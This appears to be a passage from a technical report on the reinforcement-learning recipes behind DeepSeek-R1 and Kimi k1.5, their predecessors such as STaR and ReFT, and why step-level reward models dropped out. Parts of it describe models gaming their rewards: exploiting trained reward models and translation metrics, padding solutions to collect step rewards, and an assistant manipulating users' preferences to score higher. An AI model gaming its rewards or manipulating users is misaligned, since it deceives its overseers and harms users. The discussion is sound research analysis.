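| R1-Zero, for comparison | Reinforcement learning only | 17.1% |
| 1. Cold start | Fine-tuned the base model on thousands of readable long solutions | 23.2% |
| 2. Reasoning training | Applied reinforcement learning as for R1-Zero, plus a reward for keeping to one language | 30.4% |
| 3. Second fine-tuning | Fine-tuned the base model on about 800,000 examples, most of them from the stage 2 model | 33.2% |
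| 4. General training | Applied reinforcement learning to reasoning and to everyday requests | 34.4% |

The cold-start examples came largely from R1-Zero. DeepSeek had it write several solutions to each of several thousand questions and kept the readable ones that ended in the right answer. Human annotators rewrote some of them in a more conversational style, a language model rewrote many more in the same style, and people checked the results. DeepSeek says it did this mainly to make a better product, since users like reasoning that sounds like someone thinking in the first person. It also warns that the lively style reflects design choices DeepSeek made, so R1's "Hmm" and "let me break this down" are poor evidence of what reinforcement learning produces by itself.

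The language reward in stage 2 is the share of words in the chain of thought that are in the intended language. DeepSeek added it to the accuracy reward. When DeepSeek tested the language reward on a smaller model, language mixing stopped getting worse, mathematics scores stayed about the same, and programming scores fell slightly. DeepSeek accepted the loss to make the chain of thought more readable.

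In stage 3 DeepSeek used self-training. It sampled several solutions per question from the stage 2 model and kept the correct ones, about 600,000 in all. The questions now included some whose answers a simple rule couldn't check, and for these DeepSeek used V3 to judge whether the model's answer agreed with the reference answer. About 200,000 more examples covered writing, translation, factual questions and other non-reasoning tasks.

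In stage 4, DeepSeek used different rewards for different types of task. It kept the rule-based rewards for reasoning questions. General requests have no answer key, so DeepSeek trained two reward models on ranked responses, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. The helpfulness model scored only the final summary that the user reads, which kept it from interfering with the reasoning. The harmlessness model scored the whole response, including the chain of thought.

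DeepSeek's list of training questions shows how much of the data suited each kind of reward:

| Type of question | Number | How DeepSeek scored the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26,000 | Match with the reference answer |
| Programming | 17,000 | Tests |
| Science | 22,000 | Match with the correct option (multiple choice) |
| Logic | 15,000 | Automatic check of an option or a number |
| General | 66,000 | Reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness |

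The mathematics questions range from regional contests to international olympiads, but every answer is a number, an expression or an equation. DeepSeek left out proofs because it is hard to determine whether they are correct. The programming questions are mostly contest problems, but DeepSeek also asked the model to fix 8,000 bugs from real software projects so that each project's own tests would pass.

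The later stages improved usability and programming much more than mathematics. R1's Codeforces rating was 2029, compared with 1444 for R1-Zero, and it scored 83.3% on IF-Eval, which tests instruction following. But R1-Zero scored higher on the graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond (75.8% to 71.5%) and on a Chinese mathematics olympiad (88.1% to 78.8%). Fine-tuning on readable examples and training for general requests apparently weakened the model's reasoning somewhat while making it fit for release.

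Memorized answers could have raised these scores, because DeepSeek-V3-Base's pretraining text runs to July 2024, after the 2024 AIME. DeepSeek removed texts that shared a run of ten words with a test question, but admits that this can't catch paraphrases. The 2025 AIME is a better test because it was held after R1's release. R1 solved 75% of it, while o1 solved 80% and DeepSeek-V3 about 22%. R1's lead over V3 is therefore real, even if memorization added a little to R1's 2024 score.

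### Would PPO have worked as well?

DeepSeek's own comparison suggests that GRPO wasn't essential, since PPO nearly matched it once DeepSeek raised the setting λ from the usual 0.95 to 1.0. This setting matters so much because of how PPO assigns weights.

PPO trains a value function, which estimates the final reward after every token. If the estimate rises from one token to the next, the response is going better than expected, and if it falls, worse. At the last token, the change is the actual reward minus the last estimate. PPO weights each token by the sum of the changes from that token onwards, with each change multiplied by λ once for every token in between. With λ at 0.95, a change 100 tokens later counts for 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, of its full size. In a chain of thought thousands of tokens long, most tokens' weights therefore depend on the value function's estimates and hardly at all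 on whether the answer was right.

With λ at 1.0, the intermediate estimates cancel out, so each token's weight is the final reward minus the value function's estimate at that token. GRPO also subtracts an expected reward from the final reward, but it uses the group's average as the expected reward. Tuning PPO therefore made it more like GRPO, which makes the near-tie less surprising. In both successful versions, the final reward counts in full for every token.

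Besides needing less memory and tuning, GRPO may suit long solutions better. PPO normally applies its penalty for drifting from the reference model at each token, so the penalty adds up over a long solution and may discourage the model from writing one. The difference between the algorithms could be larger at R1's full scale, but the comparison gives little evidence that R1 depended on choosing GRPO over PPO.

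*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports a small experiment that supports the same conclusion about the details of GRPO. Each run trained a one-billion-parameter model on GSM8K for 80 steps. Standard GRPO reached 52.6% accuracy. Removing both the division by length and the division by the standard deviation gave 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs, a gain no larger than the variation between runs. The prompt mattered far more: training more than doubled the model's accuracy when the prompt included three worked examples, but barely helped when it contained only the question. The experiment can't show what happens over thousands of steps on a large model, but it suggests that a model's starting behaviour can matter more than the exact formula.

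### How Moonshot prepared k1.5

After pretraining, Moonshot fine-tuned k1.5 in two stages to give it a starting point for reinforcement learning. The first stage used about a million text examples and a million examples with images, covering ordinary questions, programming, mathematics and other tasks. The second was a brief warm-up on long reasoning. According to *Kimi k1.5*, Moonshot used carefully written prompts to obtain long solutions, verified them, and fine-tuned the model on this small set. It chose solutions that showed planning, checking intermediate steps, reconsidering, and trying alternatives.

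This makes k1.5 weaker evidence than R1-Zero that a model can learn to stop and correct itself from rewards alone. Moonshot had given k1.5 examples of how to do this, and the model may be building on them, so we can't tell whether the behaviour would have appeared without them.

Moonshot was also stricter than DeepSeek about which questions it used. It worried that a model could reach the right answer through wrong reasoning, so it excluded multiple-choice and true-or-false questions as well as proofs. It also had a model answer the remaining general questions without any chain of thought, and threw out any question the model guessed right at least once in eight tries. DeepSeek trained on 22,000 multiple-choice science questions with four to eight options each. A model that guesses blindly among four options will be right in 4 of 16 attempts on average, and GRPO would give each lucky guess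 a weight of +1.73. Moonshot's filter removes much of this noise, but neither company reports how much difference easily guessed questions made.

Moonshot estimated each question's difficulty by having the fine-tuned model answer it ten times and recording how often the answer was right. Moonshot then used these estimates to remove most of the trivial questions before training.

### The learning rule of k1.5

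Moonshot calls its algorithm a variant of online mirror descent. The name refers to a family of methods that improve a model in rounds and penalize each round for moving too far from the last. In each round, the goal is to maximize

average reward − τ · KL(new model, current model)

where τ sets the strength of the penalty. This problem has an exact solution. The best new model multiplies the probability of every solution by exp(r/τ), where r is its reward, and then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Suppose that a quarter of the model's solutions are right and τ is 1. The right ones get multiplied by e, about 2.72, and the wrong ones by 1. After rescaling, the share of right solutions rises from 25% to about 48%.

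Nobody can apply this formula directly to a language model, because there are far too many possible solutions to list. Moonshot instead samples k solutions to each question and nudges the parameters towards the ideal. In the resulting update, the weight of each solution is

r − r̄

where r̄ is the average reward of the k solutions. A further term penalizes the squared logarithm of the ratio between a solution's new and old probabilities. After the update, the new model becomes the reference for the next round.

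If 4 of 16 solutions are right, this rule gives each right solution a weight of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. GRPO gives them +1.73 and −0.58. The weights differ only because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so under both rules a right solution counts three times as much as a wrong one. DeepSeek had published GRPO in 2024, and Moonshot arrived at nearly the same rule from a different starting point. Moonshot also used no value function and argued that having one could discourage useful exploration.

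The similarity offers evidence about why R1-Zero's solutions were so long. Wang and colleagues list Moonshot's algorithm among those that don't divide by length, so the model can't dilute its penalty for a wrong answer by writing more. Yet Moonshot also saw solutions grow longer as accuracy rose, most steeply on the harder benchmarks. The flaw that Liu and colleagues identified may have lengthened some models' wrong answers, but it can't be the whole reason reasoning models write so much.

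Moonshot in fact considered the growth a problem, because long solutions are expensive and users often don't want them. It added a length reward, which compares each solution with the shortest and longest ones for the same question:

λ = 0.5 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest)

This λ is unrelated to the PPO setting of the same name. A correct solution receives λ, while an incorrect one receives λ if it is negative and 0 otherwise. If the solutions range from 2,000 to 10,000 tokens, a correct solution gets +0.5 at 2,000 tokens, 0 at 6,000 and −0.5 at 10,000. An incorrect solution gets 0 at any length up to 6,000 tokens and −0.5 at 10,000. Moonshot multiplies this length reward by a chosen factor and adds it to the main reward. Using it from the start slowed learning, so Moonshot first trained without it and added it later.

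The order of the questions mattered too. Moonshot began with easier questions and moved on to harder ones, because a weak model rarely solves hard questions and so learns little from them. R1-Zero's training had the same problem when all 16 solutions in a group were wrong. In one test, Moonshot trained a model on a mixture of questions for 24 rounds and then only on hard ones, and it ended up clearly more accurate than a model trained on the mixture throughout. Moonshot also drew each question with a probability proportional to the model's failure rate on it, so a question the model solved a quarter of the time came up three times as often as one it solved three quarters of the time.

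Moonshot also tested the effect of the negative weights by comparing its rule with ReST, a form of self-training that fits the model to its best solutions and never trains it to make wrong ones less likely. ReST needed more samples to reach the same accuracy. This comparison directly measures what one ingredient contributed, unlike Moonshot's remarks on tree search and process reward models.

Kimi k1.5 scored 77.5% on the 2024 AIME and 96.2% on a 500-problem selection from MATH. Moonshot describes this as matching o1, citing o1's September 2024 AIME score of 74.4%. DeepSeek compares R1 with a December version of o1 that scored 79.2%, slightly higher than k1.5. On LiveCodeBench, k1.5 scored 62.5% and o1 scored 67.2%. Moonshot also trained a version of k1.5 to give short answers, which scored 60.8% on the AIME using an average of 3,272 tokens. GPT-4o scored 9.3%, so the short-answer version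 kept much of what k1.5 had gained from long reasoning.

### How Moonshot checked the answers

This kind of training depends on an accurate answer checker. Suppose that 4 of 16 solutions are right, but the checker rejects one of them because the model wrote the answer in an unusual form. GRPO would then give that solution a weight of −0.48, making the model less likely to repeat its correct reasoning. Moonshot put a lot of work into avoiding such errors in its two main checkers, one for programs and one for mathematics.

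Many programming problems on the web come without test cases, so Moonshot had k1.5 generate them. The model received the problem and the instructions for CYaRon, a library that produces test inputs, and wrote a generator that made 50 test cases. Moonshot then ran ten solutions known to be correct on each test. It kept a test if at least seven of the ten produced the same output, and kept the problem if at least nine of the ten passed all the remaining tests.

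Of 1,000 contest problems, about 614 had outputs that a program could compare directly, without a specially written judge. Moonshot's model produced a generator with at least 40 valid tests for 463 of these, and only 323 made it into the training set. DeepSeek used a similar method for some of its own programming data. It had an earlier model, DeepSeek-V2.5, write test generators for 7,655 contest problems. It then discarded tests that correct programs failed and selected tests that caught incorrect programs, a step that Moonshot's filter doesn't include.

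A mathematical answer can take many forms, so a simple text comparison would reject (a + 2)(a − 2) when the answer key has a² − 4. Moonshot trained two models to judge whether an answer agrees with the reference, each on about 800,000 examples. Both received the question, the reference answer and the response being judged. One, based on the reward model of OpenAI's InstructGPT, produced a single number, while the other wrote out a chain of thought before giving its verdict.

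Moonshot checked samples of both versions' verdicts by hand. The plain version was right about 84.4% of the time and the chain-of-thought version about 98.5%, so Moonshot used the chain-of-thought version in training. Grading against a reference answer is much easier than judging without one, as a verifier must, and it gives the model in training fewer weaknesses in the grader to exploit.

The recipes agree on the core of the training and differ mainly in what surrounds it:

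| | DeepSeek-R1 | Kimi k1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Main reward for reasoning | Correct final answer | Correct final answer |
| Weight of a solution | Reward minus group average, divided by standard deviation | Reward minus group average |
| Right and wrong weights with 4 of 16 right | +1.73 and −0.58 | +0.75 and −0.25 |
| Value function | None | None |
| Step rewards or tree search in the final recipe | None | None |
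| Examples of long reasoning before reinforcement learning | None for R1-Zero, thousands for R1 | A small verified set |
| Checker for mathematics | Mostly rules | Trained model that sees the reference answer |
| Checker for programs | Tests | Tests |
| Proofs | Excluded | Excluded |
| Multiple-choice questions | Included | Excluded |
| Reward for shorter solutions | None reported | Added after an initial phase |
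| Order of questions | No curriculum reported | Easier first, then harder |
| General requests | Two reward models in the last stage | Fine-tuning on examples that people had ranked and refined |
| 2024 AIME, single sample | 79.8% (R1-Zero: 77.9%) | 77.5% |

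## Had models been trained on checked answers before?

When DeepSeek and Moonshot published their recipes in January 2025, researchers had been training language models on checked answers for almost three years. Most of the early methods kept a model's correct solutions and discarded the rest. A few also trained the model to avoid its wrong solutions, as the R1 and k1.5 recipes later did, and one method from January 2024 closely resembled R1-Zero's training. These methods raised test scores, but none produced a model that reasoned like o1.

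### Imitating successes

The best-known early method is the Self-Taught Reasoner, or *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The researchers started with GPT-J, a base model with 6 billion parameters, and a prompt containing about ten worked examples. The model wrote one solution to each training question. The researchers kept the solutions that ended in the right answer, fine-tuned the original GPT-J on them, and had the improved model write the next round of solutions. When the model got a question wrong, they added the right answer to the prompt as a hint, asked for a solution leading to it, and trained on that solution as if the model had found it without the hint.

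STaR raised GPT-J's accuracy to 72.5% on CommonsenseQA, which has multiple-choice questions about everyday life. GPT-J scored 60.0% when fine-tuned to answer directly, and GPT-3, a model 30 times larger, scored 73.0%. On the grade-school math problems of GSM8K, STaR reached only 10.7%, compared with 5.8% for direct answers. After dozens of rounds, the method was still training on less than 30% of the GSM8K questions, because it had no correct solutions to the others.

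In *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) ran a single round with many more samples and called the method rejection-sampling fine-tuning. They fine-tuned LLaMA models on GSM8K's worked solutions and then sampled 100 new solutions per question. They removed solutions with a wrong answer or faulty arithmetic and those that duplicated another solution's equations, then fine-tuned the base model on the remaining solutions and the original data. The 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 35.9% to 41.7% with its own samples, and to 49.3% with samples pooled from several models.

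The 33-billion-parameter model gained nothing from its own samples. It solved the training questions in about 89 of every 100 attempts, but those 89 solutions contained fewer than three different sets of equations, so the model had little new to imitate. It might still have learned something from the other 11 attempts, but the method discarded them.

*Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* (Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) applied a similar loop to translation. In the "Grow" step, the model produced many translations of each sentence. In the "Improve" step, the researchers fine-tuned it on translations that scored above a threshold, and they repeated this step with higher thresholds before sampling again. A sentence has no single correct translation, so the original ReST used scores from a trained reward model instead of an answer checker.

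Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) added a checker in *Beyond Human Data*. Their version, ReST-EM, scored solutions as right or wrong, and they applied it to Google's PaLM 2 models on competition mathematics and programming. The models improved more when trained on their own correct solutions than on human-written ones. The gains shrank after a couple of rounds, possibly because the models were overfitting to the 7,500 mathematics problems and 2,342 programming problems. Singh and colleagues didn't use ordinary reinforcement learning because it needs fresh samples after every update, which they considered very computationally demanding for models with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters.

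### Learning from failures as well

Self-training is closer to reinforcement learning than it looks. Zelikman and colleagues write the direction in which training should move the model as the average, over its samples, of

1(answer is right) · ∇ log p(solution)

The first factor is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the second is the change to the parameters that would make the solution more likely. This is a policy gradient, the basic update of reinforcement learning, and wrong solutions contribute nothing to it because their factor is 0. R1 and k1.5 subtract the group's average reward first, which gives wrong solutions a negative weight. The subtraction makes each estimate of the update's direction less noisy and, if the samples come from the current model, leaves the average direction unchanged.

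The cookie problem shows where the noise comes from. One of the four samples correctly ended "96 ÷ 16 = 6", and another had the same working but ended "96 ÷ 16 = 8". Self-training makes every token of the first more likely and ignores the second. If the two samples are instead weighted +0.5 and −0.5, their effects on the shared working cancel, so the update only makes the final 6 more likely and the 8 less likely. Self-training would eventually make the 8 less likely too, because the probabilities must add up to 1, but it would need more samples.

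The two approaches also differ in practice. Self-training usually takes many steps on one batch of solutions, which soon stop being typical of the current model. It also keeps training on questions the model always gets right, whereas R1's rule gives them no weight. But the approaches are similar enough that a later survey, *Putting on the Thinking Hats* (2025), groups methods like STaR and methods like GRPO as "reinforced fine-tuning" and orders them by the resources they need.

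Researchers tried the full version early in programming, because tests score programs automatically. *CodeRL* (Le, Wang and colleagues, 2022) trained a 770-million-parameter model with a reward of +1 for a program that passed every test, −0.3 for one that failed a test, −0.6 for one that crashed and −1 for one that didn't compile. It subtracted from each reward the reward of the model's default program for the same problem, much as GRPO subtracts the group average. A second trained model, the critic, predicted the test results and adjusted the weight of each token.

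CodeRL solved 2.69% of the problems in the APPS benchmark with one attempt each, a record at the time. Reinforcement learning contributed little of this. In a comparison without CodeRL's extra steps at answer time, it raised the score from 2.00% to 2.20% when combined with ordinary fine-tuning, but lowered it to 1.64% when used alone. Later methods such as *RLTF* (2023) also used unit tests.

The closest relative of R1-Zero came from ByteDance. Luong, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ReFT*, briefly fine-tuned models of about 7 billion parameters on worked solutions and then trained them with PPO. A right answer earned 1, a wrong number 0.1, and no usable answer 0. They pointed out that with known answers they needed no trained reward model. The table gives their GSM8K scores, for solutions in ordinary language and for solutions written as short programs:

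| Training method | CodeLLAMA, language | CodeLLAMA, programs | Galactica, language | Galactica, programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on worked solutions | 43.6% | 63.7% | 42.7% | 58.8% |
| Self-training, one fixed batch | 45.1% | 68.0% | 42.6% | 60.7% |
| Self-training, fresh samples | 44.7% | 67.9% | 47.8% | 62.9% |
| ReFT | 53.3% | 75.3% | 48.1% | 68.9% |

Luong and colleagues concluded that wrong solutions are essential to the training. The first, second and fourth columns fit that conclusion, but in the third, self-training with fresh samples did almost as well as ReFT. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of wrong solutions, because ReFT penalized the model for drifting from its starting point and self-training did not. Without that penalty, ReFT's accuracy fell to zero.

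ReFT could also reward wrong reasoning on multiple-choice questions if the model chose the correct option, a problem that later led Moonshot to exclude such questions. Asked for the area of a rhombus, a model calculated 172, which wasn't among the options, then chose the correct option, 198, and the checker rewarded the whole solution. On the multiple-choice test containing this question, with solutions in ordinary language, ReFT fell behind self-training for Galactica and was barely ahead for CodeLLAMA (60.1% to 59.8%). It led with both models once the researchers removed the options.

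In February 2024, DeepSeek introduced GRPO with DeepSeekMath, a 7-billion-parameter model. GRPO raised the model's GSM8K score from 82.9% to 88.2%, but the rewards came from a trained reward model, which DeepSeek later replaced with rules for R1-Zero. In November, Nathan Lambert and colleagues at AI2 released Tülu 3 and gave the approach its current name, "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". In the last stage of training, they used PPO on mathematics problems and on instructions that a program can check. This raised the 8-billion-parameter version's GSM8K score from 84.3% to 87.6%. Tülu 3 appeared two months after o1, so o1 can't have built on it.

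### Moonshot's test of the difference

Moonshot's comparison of k1.5's own training rule with ReST is the most direct evidence on whether failures matter for long reasoning. *Kimi k1.5* reports that its rule needed fewer samples than ReST to reach the same accuracy on eleven benchmarks, mostly in mathematics and science. We'd expect this if negative weights mainly make the updates less noisy.

The runs lasted only about 50 steps, and neither method got much beyond 40% on the AIME, whereas the finished k1.5 scored 77.5%. The runs show which method learns faster at first, but not whether ReST would have caught up or ever produced the same kind of reasoning. Moonshot was also comparing its own algorithm with somebody else's, in a single setup, and doesn't say how carefully it tuned ReST.

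Imitating successes isn't always weaker than reinforcement learning. Moonshot says the gap between ReST and reinforcement learning is smaller in other fields, and cites Gulcehre and colleagues. In that group's translation experiment, ReST was well ahead of PPO, with an average reward of 83.1 compared with 71.6. That run of ReST used more samples than PPO, but a shorter run with fewer samples still scored 77.8. This doesn't contradict Moonshot's result, because translations are short and a trained model scored them.

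Later researchers have combined the two. *ReST-RL* (2025) uses rewards to select promising partial solutions, has the model write new completions for them, and trains on those completions with reinforcement learning. This worked better than plain GRPO on several programming benchmarks.

### Why long reasoning didn't appear earlier

If the basic method existed in 2022, we need to explain why nobody got an o1 from it before 2024. The earlier projects each lacked something that R1-Zero had:

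| Method | Model size (parameters) | Source of the reward | Learned from failures? |
|---|---|---|---|
| STaR (2022) | 6 billion | Known answers | No |
| CodeRL (2022) | 770 million | Tests, plus a trained critic | Yes |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (2023) | 7 to 33 billion | Known answers | No |
| ReST-EM (2023) | PaLM 2, undisclosed | Known answers and tests | No |
| ReFT (January 2024) | 7 billion | Known answers | Yes |
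| DeepSeekMath (February 2024) | 7 billion | Trained reward model | Yes |
| Tülu 3 (November 2024) | 8 and 70 billion | Known answers and rules | Yes |
| R1-Zero (January 2025) | 671 billion, 37 billion active | Known answers and tests | Yes |

Weak base models are a good explanation for the results of 2022, because a model that almost never answers correctly has almost no correct answers to learn from. Zelikman and colleagues found that GPT-2 couldn't begin to improve even on simple addition, and GPT-J solved only 3.1% of GSM8K before training. By 2023 the larger models no longer had this limitation, at least on grade-school problems. The 33-billion-parameter LLaMA solved more than half of the test questions.

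Output limits were too low for long reasoning. CodeRL allowed 512 tokens and ReFT 1,024, while R1 used an average of 8,793 on contest problems. But the researchers had little reason to allow more. GSM8K problems take between two and eight steps, and STaR's solutions usually had as many steps as the human ones or fewer. A model that can solve a problem in three lines gets no extra reward for writing thirty. The easy questions were probably a bigger obstacle than the output limits, although Singh and colleagues did train on competition problems.

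ReFT's PPO decay settings were another weakness. The two settings multiply to 0.95 per token, and DeepSeek later found that PPO did much worse than GRPO at that rate. This decay matters little over the hundred or so tokens of a grade-school solution, but a great deal over thousands of tokens.

Too little training is a plausible explanation for the self-training methods, most of which stopped after a few rounds. It explains ReFT less well, because ReFT went through some 7,500 GSM8K questions 300 times, generating about 2.2 million solutions. R1-Zero had generated only about twice as many, 4.1 million, by step 8,000, when "wait" became frequent in its reasoning. The two differ far more in the length of their solutions and the difficulty of their questions.

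Trained reward models limit how long a developer can usefully train, because the model being trained learns to exploit them. Gulcehre and colleagues found that models trained with PPO quickly exploited weaknesses in two automatic measures of translation quality, so scores rose while the translations got worse. This problem may have held back DeepSeekMath, but it can't have held back STaR or ReFT, which checked answers directly.

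The papers also suggest an explanation that gets less attention, which is that researchers deliberately kept their models close to where they started. Zelikman and colleagues restarted from the original GPT-J in every round, and noticed that leaving the worked examples in the prompt kept the model's style from drifting. Singh and colleagues also restarted from the base model each time. ReFT penalized the model for moving away from a version fine-tuned on solutions that GPT-3.5 had written. These precautions protected against collapse and overfitting, but they also kept the models' solutions short and conventional. DeepSeek replaced its reference model every 400 steps and Moonshot did so every round, which allowed the style to change. Nobody in this group of papers tested a moving reference over a long run, so this explanation remains a conjecture.

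### Is this line the parent of the recipes?

The case that R1-Zero descends from ReFT is very strong. Both have the same central loop of sampling solutions, checking the answers and learning from successes and failures. Luong and colleagues listed a version of ReFT without the initial fine-tuning as future work, and R1-Zero was such a version a year later.

Both recipes also use plain self-training. DeepSeek used it to produce about 600,000 of R1's fine-tuning examples. Moonshot used it to expand the mathematics and programming data for its first fine-tuning stage, because automatic checks were more accurate than human judgment in those subjects. Moonshot also tried a variant for shortening answers, which samples eight solutions to a question and trains on the shortest correct one.

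In its discussion of related work, DeepSeek describes STaR as repeatedly fine-tuning a model on its own reasoning that led to correct answers. It says its own method instead applies reinforcement learning with outcome rewards directly to a base model, without fine-tuning it first. This is true of R1-Zero but not of R1, which was first fine-tuned on thousands of worked examples. STaR also started from a base model, with only a handful of examples in the prompt, so the real differences are R1-Zero's use of failed attempts, its constant supply of fresh samples, and its scale.

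Researchers outside the companies saw STaR as a natural starting point. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) appeared in the same month as R1. It describes the core of STaR as generating reasoning "through sampling and verification" and asks how a similar loop could teach a model to search for a solution as well as state one.

The main objection to calling this method the missing piece is that it had been known since 2022, yet nobody built o1 then. Moonshot lends this some support by reporting that earlier published work on reinforcement learning for language models had not produced competitive results. The timing does show that something besides the idea of checking answers must have changed by 2024. The most likely candidates are stronger base models, harder questions and room for longer solutions.

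Training on checked answers may still have been important even though it had been tried before, because a necessary method can depend on others that come later. The same general approach raised GPT-J's score on grade-school math problems from 3.1% to 10.7%, and R1-Zero's score on the AIME from 15.6% to 77.9%. The second improvement required a far better starting model, but that model scored only 15.6% before the training.

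The claim that any single paper was necessary is harder to defend. Singh and colleagues list at least half a dozen earlier methods that alternate between sampling outputs and training on the ones that scored well, including one for translation from 2016 and one for robot control from 2007. Because so many groups arrived at the same approach, DeepSeek and Moonshot would very probably have found it without STaR.

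## Why did rewards for individual steps drop out?

Training on checked answers rewards any route to the right answer, including the 4 + 2 solution to the cookie problem. Researchers hoped to fix this with process reward models (PRMs), which score each step, and by 2023 OpenAI had strong results with one. Yet neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot used step rewards in its final recipe, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether it used them to train o1. DeepSeek tried a PRM and found that the benefit didn't justify the extra computation. Moonshot's theoretical objection applies only to some step rewards. Together with later research, this is evidence against using a trained model to judge and reward the correctness of each step, but much weaker evidence against step rewards in general.

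### Right answers and sound reasoning

In 2022, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared the two kinds of feedback using a 70-billion-parameter model and the grade-school math problems in GSM8K. They measured how often the final answer was wrong, and had people look for faulty steps in the solutions that reached the right answer. In a problem about how many face masks a man uses in two days, a model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and still reached the correct answer, 12.

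The table shows the main results. Every system drew 96 solutions per problem and then chose among them.

| How the solver learned | How the system chose an answer | Wrong answers | Right answers with faulty reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-training on its own right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Fine-tuning on human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Fine-tuning on human solutions | Verifier trained on final answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
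| Fine-tuning on human solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Fine-tuning, then training against the verifier | Verifier trained on final answers | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Fine-tuning, then training against the PRM | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Self-training produced almost as many right answers as imitating human solutions, but much more faulty reasoning. Adding a trained judge of either kind removed most of it.

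The last row is an early test of step rewards in training. At each step the solver wrote 96 candidate lines, the PRM picked the best one, and the solver continued from there. The researchers then fine-tuned the solver on the finished solutions. This worked no better than training against a verifier that had learned only from final answers. When each solver gave a single answer, the PRM-trained one was wrong 34.4% of the time, the verifier-trained one 31.2%, and one trained directly on right answers 35.0%.

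The PRM was at a disadvantage because it was trained on only 1,560 human-labelled solutions. But the verifier also scored steps more accurately than its training would suggest. Its scores matched the human step labels 85% of the time, compared with 77% for the final-answer labels used to train it. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step is easier for a model than working out the answer itself. They warn that the result may be specific to mathematics, where bad steps rarely lead to correct answers.

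They also had a safety reason for preferring step feedback. An assistant trained to maximise its users' total satisfaction could raise its score by nudging them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead judge each action by itself, an action gets no extra reward if it later changes their preferences, so training doesn't encourage this manipulation.

### What *Let's Verify Step by Step* tested

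OpenAI made a much larger attempt the following year. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) moved from grade-school problems to the competition problems of MATH and paid people to label about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions. A version of GPT-4 trained to write one step per line generated the solutions. Labelers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, and stopped at the first negative one. The researchers mostly showed them solutions with wrong final answers that the current process reward model (PRM) rated highly, because the PRM must have missed a mistake in each one.

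The PRM gives each step a probability of being correct, and a solution's score is the product of these probabilities. If the three lines of the correct cookie solution get 0.98, 0.97 and 0.96, the solution scores 0.91. If the last line is instead "96 ÷ 16 = 8" and gets 0.05, the score falls to about 0.05.

The system solved 78.2% of 500 test problems by choosing the highest-scoring of 1,860 solutions to each. The researchers also tested it on recent science and mathematics exams that couldn't have been in the model's training data, using 100 samples per question. The PRM chose a right answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a verifier trained on final answers and 61.3% for majority voting.

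The large PRM and the large verifier had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a fairer test with small models. They trained these judges on identical solutions, using the large PRM in place of human labelers and changing only the kind of feedback. The judges trained on step feedback did better at every dataset size. The researchers think this is because most attempts at a hard problem contain a mistake somewhere, so a label of "wrong" adds very little information, and a judge trained on outcomes still has to work out where the mistake is. They attribute the near-tie in the 2022 study to its small number of step labels.

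Lightman and colleagues build on the safety argument made at DeepMind. Outcome rewards use results as a stand-in for good behaviour, and a model may learn to exploit the difference between the two. Step rewards directly favour reasoning that people endorse and can follow. Safer methods often make a model less capable, a loss known as an alignment tax, and competitive pressure then discourages developers from using them. In this case, the safer method also got more problems right. Lightman and colleagues called this a "negative alignment tax" and hoped it would lead more developers to adopt the method.

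However, "Let's Verify Step by Step" measured this benefit only for re-ranking. It did not train the solver against the PRM's scores, which it described as a natural next step outside its scope. The difference matters because re-ranking scores solutions that haven't been optimised to get high scores from the PRM. In one of the paper's examples, the solver counts the ways two people can end up exchanging balls of the same colour, misses half of them, and gets a high score from the PRM. In re-ranking, that mistake affects only one problem, but in reinforcement learning the high score would make the solver more likely to count that way again.

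Picking the best of 1,860 solutions gives a verifier many chances to choose a convincing wrong one, and this PRM held up well. The verifier trained on final answers made this mistake slightly more often on the easiest problems as the number of samples grew. But reinforcement learning is a much harder test. R1-Zero wrote about 5.3 million solutions during training, and each update made it better at producing whatever earned a reward.

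### DeepSeek's three objections

*DeepSeek-R1* cites both studies and calls a PRM a reasonable way to guide a model towards better solutions, but it gives three reasons why PRMs disappointed in practice.

One reason is that steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Lightman and colleagues avoided the problem by teaching their solver to put each step on its own line. A long chain of thought has no such structure. In one example, R1-Zero wrote "Wait, wait" and started an algebra problem again. It isn't clear whether that was a step, or whether the abandoned work before it should count as a mistake.

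Labelling individual steps is also difficult. DeepSeek found that models may not label them well enough and that labelling by people doesn't scale. OpenAI's labellers worked through 75,000 solutions, about as many as R1-Zero wrote in 147 of its 10,400 training steps. A PRM generalises from examples, so it doesn't need a label for every solution. But R1-Zero's solutions became much longer during training, so labels on early solutions would have been a poor guide to later ones.

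DeepSeek's last objection is that a trained PRM "inevitably" leads to reward hacking, and that retraining it to counter this takes computation and complicates the whole process. DeepSeek also used its models of user preferences only in the last 400 of the 1,700 training steps in R1's final stage because of the risk of reward hacking.

The way a developer combines the step scores can create further loopholes. Wang and colleagues explain that the usual approach, adding up the rewards of all future steps, accumulates the PRM's errors and lets the model exploit steps with undeservedly high scores. If a PRM gives 0.9 to any harmless line, five such lines earn 4.5 and fifty earn 45, so the model learns to pad its solutions. Multiplying the scores, as Lightman and colleagues did, penalizes long solutions instead. If every step gets 0.99, a solution with 10 steps scores 0.90 and one with 300 steps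 scores 0.05. Lightman and colleagues noticed only a slight bias against longer solutions, but it would be severe in a reasoning model.

DeepSeek found that a PRM was good at re-ranking a model's answers and could help to guide a search, which agrees with what Lightman and colleagues had measured. But it concluded that in large-scale reinforcement learning, the advantages were limited compared with the extra computation. That conclusion depends on what other rewards are available. DeepSeek had tens of thousands of questions with known answers or tests, so an outcome reward took very little computation.

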